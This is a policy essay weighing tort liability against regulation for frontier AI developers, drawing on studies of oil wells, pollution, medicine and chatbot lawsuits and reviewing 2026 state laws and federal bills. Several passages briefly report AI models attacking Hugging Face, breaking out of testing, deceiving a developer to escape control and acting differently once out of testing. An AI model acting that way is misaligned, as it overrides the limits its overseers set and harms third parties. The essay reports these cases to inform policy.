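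The results may be weak partly because so few medical mistakes lead to malpractice claims. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Insurance pays most successful claims, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on past mistakes. In terms of the earlier model, the doctor expects to bear a tiny share of the harm, so changing the size of awards makes little difference.

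Changing what counts as reasonable care may matter more than capping damages. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Anupam Jena, 2016) studied states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national standards. The quality of treatment seemed to improve where the new standard demanded more, while capping damages had no clear effect. For AI, this supports Hand's view that a court should sometimes demand more than an industry's usual practice. Courts could do so more easily in medicine, however, because doctors elsewhere had already shown what better care looked like.

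### When bad publicity costs more than the damages

A lawsuit can hurt a company even if the company pays little in damages, because the publicity may drive away customers and investors. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, 2017) measured how share prices changed when British authorities announced penalties for financial misconduct. The damage to the companies' reputations cost their shareholders nearly nine times as much as the fines, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. The study found no loss of reputation when the misconduct had hurt third parties.

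Pollution fits the same pattern. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' market value fell by about as much as they had to pay in fines, damages and cleanup costs. Investors apparently expected few customers to leave over pollution that harmed other people. Both studies mainly cover penalties from public authorities, but private lawsuits would probably work in much the same way. Damage to a company's reputation is therefore least likely to substitute for liability when the victims are not its customers, and those are the victims who most need liability.

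Even a rich company may cause harm in the hope of never having to pay for it. For years DuPont released C8, a chemical used to make Teflon, into drinking water near a plant in West Virginia. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, studied internal documents that came out in the resulting trials. The pollution eventually cost DuPont around $1 billion, but they conclude that the risk had made financial sense, given the modest chance of getting caught. DuPont controlled most of the information about the danger, which delayed lawsuits and bad publicity.

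This is one case, and Shapira and Zingales could study it only because the company was caught. It is still a useful warning about frontier developers that keep their test results private, because even a company worth $800 billion will give less weight to a possible lawsuit if it expects that nobody could prove the claim.

### How closely these industries resemble frontier AI

None of these industries combines all the features that make AI catastrophes difficult for tort law.

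| Setting | Mostly strangers harmed? | Rare, enormous losses? | Few companies? | Fast-changing technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil and gas | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chemical plants | Partly | Sometimes | No | No |
| Medical implants | No | Sometimes | Partly | Yes |
| Hospitals | No | No | No | Partly |
| Frontier AI | Yes, in the cases of most concern | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Texas and *Bestfoods* results are the most relevant to AI because many of the victims were strangers to the companies, and the companies could avoid paying part of the damages. They are strong evidence that the judgment-proof problem occurs in practice. They also suggest that even incomplete liability can matter, since the Texas bonds changed companies' behavior while covering only a fraction of the damage.

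But Texas producers and their insurers already knew what precautions to take, such as how to plug a well, and a state inspector could check the work. An AI insurer would have to judge whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. Texas could also lose hundreds of producers and still have thousands left, whereas losing one of five frontier developers to a bond requirement would change the AI industry a great deal.

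Medicine and consumer products are less useful for judging how liability affects harm to strangers, but they show that badly designed liability can do damage. Fear of lawsuits led some suppliers to stop selling materials to implant makers. A similar withdrawal is a particular concern for open-weight models and for small AI companies whose partners are richer than they are.

### Have lawsuits changed AI companies' safeguards?

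Chatbot companies changed their products after families sued them. When Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, the company announced new protections for minors, including a message directing users to a suicide helpline. That December it introduced a separate model for teenagers, days after families in Texas filed another suit. OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raine family sued it in August 2025, and launched them in September.

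The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, and the changes addressed the kind of harm the families alleged. But newspapers reported the deaths at the same time, so the companies might have acted even if they had expected to pay nothing. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission also ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the next month. When Character Technologies announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats, it cited news reports and questions from regulators, though a company defending itself in court has good reason not to credit the lawsuit.

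In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta rules that had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and a US senator opened an investigation. Within weeks, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm with them. Publicity and political pressure can evidently produce this kind of change without a lawsuit over a death. They may work especially well when the victims are children whose parents are paying attention.

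All these changes protect a company's own users. There is much less evidence that liability leads companies to protect strangers. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, but LASST did not sue over the attack until September, so that lawsuit cannot have caused the pause. Fear of future lawsuits may have contributed. If LASST wins the court order it wants, the lawsuit's effect will be easier to trace, because OpenAI will have to obey the order.

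## Should governments rely on liability, regulation or both?

Liability makes a company pay after it has hurt someone. Under regulation, the government sets rules beforehand, such as requiring a company to test a model or get permission to release it, and can punish violations even if nobody gets hurt. In 1984 Steven Shavell proposed four factors for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

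### Shavell's four tests

Liability has an advantage over regulation when a company understands its own risks and precautions better than the government does, because the company can act on what it knows, while a regulator might set the wrong rule. Frontier developers train and test the models, employ many of the leading experts and can see how customers use their products. But a government may know more about some dangers, such as which weapons terrorists are trying to make. Nobody knows much about other risks, such as a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

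Regulation has an advantage over liability whenever the harm could exceed what the company is able to pay. A developer worth $800 billion has little more to lose from a $5 trillion cyberattack than from an $800 billion one. A regulator could fine the same developer $100 million for skipping a test, before any disaster had happened and while the developer could still pay.

A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on how the harm occurs. Hugging Face eventually learned whose models had attacked it, but the victims of a criminal who used a downloaded model might never learn whose model it was. A regulator doesn't need to trace an injury to a model to check whether the developer installed safeguards.

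Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because society pays for trials only after accidents, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. But unusually few companies develop frontier AI, which limits the cost of inspecting them. If regulation cost $200 million a year, including losses from delayed releases, it would pay for itself by reducing the annual chance of a $200 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point.

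Governments can use both liability and regulation. A formal model that Shavell published the same year shows how the two can work together. In an invented illustration, two developers look the same to a regulator, but an accident at the first would do $2 billion of harm and one at the second $20 billion. Each has a 2 percent risk of an accident if it takes no precautions. Each can halve that risk by spending $10 million or cut it to 0.5 percent by spending $50 million. The best outcome is for the first developer to spend $10 million and the second to spend $50 million. Each expects to pay for 45 percent of any harm it does.

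| Policy | First developer spends | Second developer spends | Precautions plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $0 | $50 million | $190 million |
| Regulation alone | $50 million | $50 million | $210 million |
| Liability and a required minimum of $10 million | $10 million | $50 million | $180 million |

A regulator acting alone has to require the same amount from both companies, and $50 million is a better requirement than $10 million even though it is too much for the first company. If liability pushes the second, more dangerous company to exceed the minimum, the regulator can require only $10 million. This works only if liability is strong enough. If the companies expected to pay for only 10 percent of the harm, the second would stop at the $10 million minimum, and the regulator would do better to require $50 million from both.

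### Gap-filler or centerpiece?

In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should fill the gap until the United States regulated frontier AI, and support the regulator after that. If they had to pick one, they would probably pick regulation.

They still saw good reasons to keep lawsuits. A court can judge a new technology case by case, while a regulator has to keep rewriting its rules. Companies may find it harder to win over judges in 50 states than one agency, although they can lobby legislatures to limit liability. The threat of damages makes it more expensive to break a safety rule, which helps when a regulator has trouble detecting violations. Courts don't usually treat obeying the rules as a complete defense, so companies have some reason to do more than the rules require.

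They have doubts about relying on tort law alone, partly because it is slow. A case can take years, sometimes decades, and most cases end in settlements that leave the law unclear. They also share Trout's worry that the companies most eager to release a model may be those that most underestimate its danger. Such companies will not fear lawsuits over harm they don't expect, but regulation would bind them whatever they believed.

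Weil replied that August that liability should be central, because regulators know less than the companies do and would make some rules too strict and others too lax. He thinks developers who expected to pay for the harm would adopt clearly worthwhile precautions even without rules requiring them. He agrees that courts move slowly, but says a legislature could write the liability rules in advance.

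Weil also contrasts AI with nuclear power. A regulator can order a utility to make a nuclear plant safe because engineers know how to do it. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so Weil concludes that no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some capability level could ensure safety.

This is a good argument against rules that prescribe a particular safety technique, but a weaker one against rules that make a company test for dangerous abilities, report accidents and let inspectors in, because a regulator can demand these without knowing how to solve the underlying problem. If the tests showed that nobody could make a certain model safe, a regulator with the necessary power could block its release. Liability would stop the release only if the company agreed that the model was dangerous and had enough to lose.

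Both sides want legislatures to strengthen liability, and both accept some regulation. They differ most over catastrophes too large for a company to pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues regard these as an obvious case for regulation, while Weil would use punitive damages for near misses. His case for relying mainly on liability depends heavily on whether courts or legislatures will adopt those damages.

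Ramakrishnan has since moved toward regulation. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed rules might be premature, because highly dangerous abilities hadn't yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote that such abilities were emerging, and that relying mainly on liability and penalties after the fact was becoming untenable.

### What Weil thinks liability cannot reach

Weil accepts that some harm would escape even a well-designed liability system. In one hypothetical example, written before Meta had released Llama 4, Meta publishes the model's weights and Chinese developers learn enough from them to move closer to the frontier. Competitive pressure then leads OpenAI to hurry, take less care and release a system that hurts people. Victims might be able to sue OpenAI, but no court would plausibly make Meta pay.

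Suppose Meta's decision raised the chance of a $100 billion accident at OpenAI from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, adding $500 million of expected harm that Meta has no reason to count. If OpenAI expects to pay for all the harm, it will weigh the full 1.5 percent when it decides how fast to go. Liability can therefore moderate OpenAI's response to a race while failing to discourage Meta from starting it. Weil suggests regulating the release of open models directly. He would also consider international cooperation and antitrust exemptions for safety agreements between companies.

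Governments are hard to influence through lawsuits too. Many have immunity, and Weil doubts that the threat of damages would sway officials even if governments waived it, because officials care more about politics than about the treasury's losses. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would become much less effective, and so would most ordinary regulation, since the government would be regulating itself.

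A company that would have to pay for the consequences of a stolen model may still be unable to keep out a hostile government's hackers. Weil thinks this may call for both security rules and direct help from the company's own government. He favors prizes and other public money for safety research, which also helps competitors who did not pay for it.

### Testing a model before approving it

An economic model by Guerreiro and colleagues describes more precisely when requiring approval before release is better than making developers pay for harm afterwards. In the model, a developer chooses how much its new algorithm differs from existing technology. A more ambitious algorithm is worth more to users, but its effects on everyone else are less certain. The developer can release it to a small group first to learn something about those effects.

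If a developer has to pay for all the harm its algorithm causes, and everyone agrees about the risk, the developer will test, release and withdraw the algorithm exactly as society would want. This is no longer true when the developer cannot pay in full. Suppose an algorithm earns $100 per user and has a 10 percent chance of doing $2,000 of harm to strangers for each user. The expected harm is $200 per user, which is more than the algorithm earns, so releasing it untested is a mistake. But if the developer can never pay more than its revenue, it expects to pay only $10 per user and releases the algorithm anyway.

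A regulator could require a small trial first. If the trial revealed whether the algorithm was harmful, and the regulator approved it only if it was harmless, society would gain $90 per user on average, ignoring the cost of the trial. In the full model, trials only reduce uncertainty. Society may even be better off with a more ambitious algorithm than an unregulated developer would build, because a regulator can withdraw it if it turns out badly.

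Guerreiro and colleagues call this policy second best because it doesn't control what the developer builds. A regulator could announce that it would reject anything riskier than the ideal algorithm. But once a developer had paid to build a somewhat riskier one that still did more good than harm, the regulator would want to approve it. A developer that expects this may build something too risky.

The argument for testing also assumes that a trial on a tiny group does almost no harm. That is reasonable for an algorithm that might gradually polarize voters, but dangerous for a model that could break out of the test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Such a model could do harm before the regulator decides whether to approve its release, so the regulator would also need to supervise the testing.

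### When lawsuits discourage a company from looking

A developer that investigates whether its model has hurt people may collect evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious drawbacks of relying on liability. A record of careful testing can help the company show that it took reasonable care, but it can also help victims prove that the model caused their injuries. If the record shows that the company knew of the danger, it may also lead to punitive damages.

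Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentives for decades, but American regulators can order them to test their products and report the results. Ramakrishnan wrote that no comparable system covered AI. He found this especially troubling because society depended on a few companies to discover how the most capable models might go wrong.

Switching to strict liability would solve only part of the problem. A company would have less reason to hide carelessness, though juries may still award more to the victims of a careless defendant. It would have more reason to avoid learning that its model caused the harm, because causation would be enough to make it liable. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can avoid creating a record by releasing a model's weights instead of running the model on its own servers. Negligence law discourages this somewhat, because a jury might find the riskier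 kind of release careless.

He suggests that legislatures consider imposing damages beyond compensation on a developer that harms someone and did not discover and disclose the incident, or did not take reasonable steps to do so. They could also impose extra damages on a developer that had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had failed to hire such outsiders could be personally liable. He lists similar sanctions for a developer that did not use a precaution a comparable company already used, if that precaution would plausibly have prevented the harm.

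Extra damages for concealing harm have to be very large to deter it if victims are unlikely to discover what happened. Suppose a developer learns that its model probably did $100 million of harm. The victims have a 90 percent chance of winning if the developer tells them, but only a 20 percent chance of finding out and winning if it keeps quiet. Disclosure would cost the developer $90 million on average and silence $20 million, so it will keep quiet unless a court would award more than $450 million against a company that concealed the harm. If the victims' chance were 2 percent, the award would have to exceed $4.5 billion.

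Outside auditors can help by making discovery more likely. If they raised the victims' chance of winning after a cover-up to 50 percent, an award of just over $180 million would be enough. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditors may prefer ones who don't look very hard, so auditors need protection from being dropped for reporting bad news.

Van der Merwe and colleagues proposed a gentler approach, in which the law would require developers to investigate and document risks and would count the record as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability alone would be enough. He wants a legal duty to investigate, and independent bodies with the power to check that developers are investigating properly. Regulation can create a similar temptation, because a company has a reason to run an easy test if it expects a bad result to block its product. An agency that can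 run its own tests depends less on the company's willingness to look for risks.

### What current laws and bills would change

California and New York have adopted disclosure duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

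Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The RAISE Act is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. The version New York's legislature passed in 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

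Only the state attorney general can enforce either law's safety duties against a developer. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $30 billion of annual revenue earns in less than 20 minutes. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are too small to be much of a deterrent by themselves.

The laws do not replace negligence suits, and they may matter more in those suits. A plaintiff can compare a developer's conduct with the plan it published, and courts often treat the violation of a safety law as evidence of carelessness. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes it harder for a company to suppress what its staff have found. But most of SB 53's categories of critical incident involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm. A near miss like the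 attack on Hugging Face might not count as a critical incident unless the model had deceived its developer to escape control.

In late 2026, the federal debate was increasingly about who should pay. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the Trump administration as embracing liability to enforce AI safety. Proposals in Congress differ in whether they help victims sue or give the government power to act.

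| Measure | Status | Who could act against a developer | What the developer would have to do or answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | State attorney general | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | State attorney general | Similar duties |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Introduced by October 1, 2026 | Prosecutors and civil plaintiffs | Hacking by AI agents |
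| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | People harmed by AI agents | Harm done by its agents |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Draft, September 2026 | Federal government | Meet a duty of care, withhold unsafe models |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Federal government | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents, undergo audits |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision, October 2026 | Federal government, through a court | Withhold a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

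None of the federal measures had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply to both developers and businesses that operate AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Covering both matters when a small business deploys a powerful agent and cannot pay for the damage. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that supporters of such liability argued it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

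Because the bill covers hacking in general, it could apply to near misses as well as catastrophes. The threat of prison could also deter an executive whose company could never pay for the harm. The strength of that deterrent would depend on what prosecutors had to prove about the executive's state of mind. If they had to prove intent, they would rarely convict anyone over an AI agent that misbehaved on its own.

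Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (press release, Targeted News Service) is more focused on victims. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal version of products liability. A useful way to judge any such bill is to ask whether it covers agents that attack someone during a test, since ordinary products liability probably would not.

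Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on the same day as Trahan's draft. The two plans could complement each other, since making it easier to sue does little about harm too large for any company to pay for.

The Senate's September draft bill goes furthest toward regulation. It would create a duty of care for AI companies and allow the federal government to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The duty resembles the one in negligence law, but its effect on incentives depends on who can enforce it. If only an agency can, companies have less to fear once that agency loses interest, has its budget cut or loses its best staff.

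Anthropic's draft sets a high threshold for federal action. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that the draft defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion of damage, much like SB 53. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from an arbitrary regulator, but it would also make the power hard to use against a danger that experts disagree about or that might take a year to appear.

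### Immunity for companies that follow the rules

Some proposals would reduce a developer's liability in return for certain precautions. The Illinois bill would not hold developers liable for mere carelessness if they publish their safety plans. Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance would let private bodies certify developers, and would protect certified developers from tort claims when customers misuse their products.

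The RISE Act, a narrower federal bill from 2025, would give AI developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools to serve clients, if the developers disclose how the model works and its limits. It has little to do with mass harm to strangers.

Immunity can encourage companies to join a voluntary scheme and makes their costs easier to predict, but it also removes the reason to do more than the scheme requires. A company that could pay for Ramakrishnan's $200 billion disaster would choose the $200 million safety regime if it were liable for the full amount. But if the $10 million regime earned it immunity, it could stop there and run ten times the risk.

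Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that even conditional immunity could freeze safety practices while researchers still know little about what works. A legislature could reduce this danger by letting compliance count as evidence of care without making it a complete defense. It could also make the immunity expire after a year or two, so that companies would have to meet a newer standard to renew it.

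### Federal law and state lawsuits

Most American tort law is state law, which Congress can override, or "pre-empt". A federal statute that created a regulator could therefore also block the lawsuits that would have supported the regulator's work.

The Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, shows why the wording matters. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the bill would enforce its national standards through civil penalties and court orders. In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the bill does too little about the dangers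 of advanced AI.

A state statute that made frontier developers strictly liable would probably count as targeting development. An ordinary negligence claim probably would not, because negligence law also covers drivers and builders, but a developer would have a strong incentive to argue that the claim did target development. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.

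Several other proposals would also override state law to some degree. Stan reports that the Senate's duty-of-care draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. Anthropic told The Next Web that its wording on this was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, combines a duty to prevent foreseeable harm with limited pre-emption. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the act would let states adopt stronger protections. It adds that the act's savings clause, which preserves other laws, may leave considerable room for general state law.

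Courts have sometimes read pre-emption broadly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the maker of a catheter that had burst in his artery. Federal law barred states from adding "requirements" to those for approved medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that this term covered the duties behind his negligence and strict liability claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag, even though the federal statute had a savings clause, because the suit conflicted with a federal policy of letting manufacturers choose among safety devices.

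If Congress wants liability to support a new AI regulator, it should say explicitly that victims can still sue a developer that obeyed federal rules. A national standard would spare companies from having to follow 50 different sets of rules, but Congress can standardize testing and reporting without removing the duty to pay for harm.

### Developers abroad and downloadable models

A strong liability law in one country could push AI development to countries with weaker laws. Weil notes that a foreign developer would still be liable for injuries it caused in the stricter country, but victims might collect nothing if the developer had few assets there. An American court would also need to find that the developer had enough connection with the state to be sued there, which may be hard to show if the developer only posted a model online.

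A treaty could require two countries to enforce each other's court judgments. Weil mentions the United States and China, but recognizes that an agreement between them may not be feasible. A government might hesitate to let foreign juries bankrupt one of its leading AI companies. It might be more willing to agree on a few precautions that would also protect its own citizens, such as testing whether models can help people make biological weapons.

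Domestic regulation is also hard to apply to a developer abroad, but a regulator can act on domestic companies. It could require cloud providers to check a dangerous foreign model before hosting it, or stop hospitals and power companies from using one that hasn't passed certain tests. Liability can work through the same companies, since a business that carelessly deploys a foreign model may have to pay for the harm the model causes. Neither approach would do much to stop a criminal who runs a downloaded copy on a private computer.

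Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, no court or regulator can get them all back. Precautions therefore matter most before publication, when the developer can still test whether someone could remove the safeguards or retrain the model for an attack. Ramakrishnan adds that publishing a model with dangerous hacking abilities may sometimes do more good than harm, because defenders can use it too. A regulator deciding whether to allow publication would have to weigh those benefits.

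Strict American rules could also make foreign downloadable models more attractive to customers, which is a reason to concentrate the most expensive requirements on abilities that foreign models don't yet have. If American developers delayed or restricted such an ability, software companies and hospitals could use the time to fix weaknesses before a foreign developer released something similar. The benefit would depend on how far behind foreign developers were and on whether the companies and hospitals used the time.
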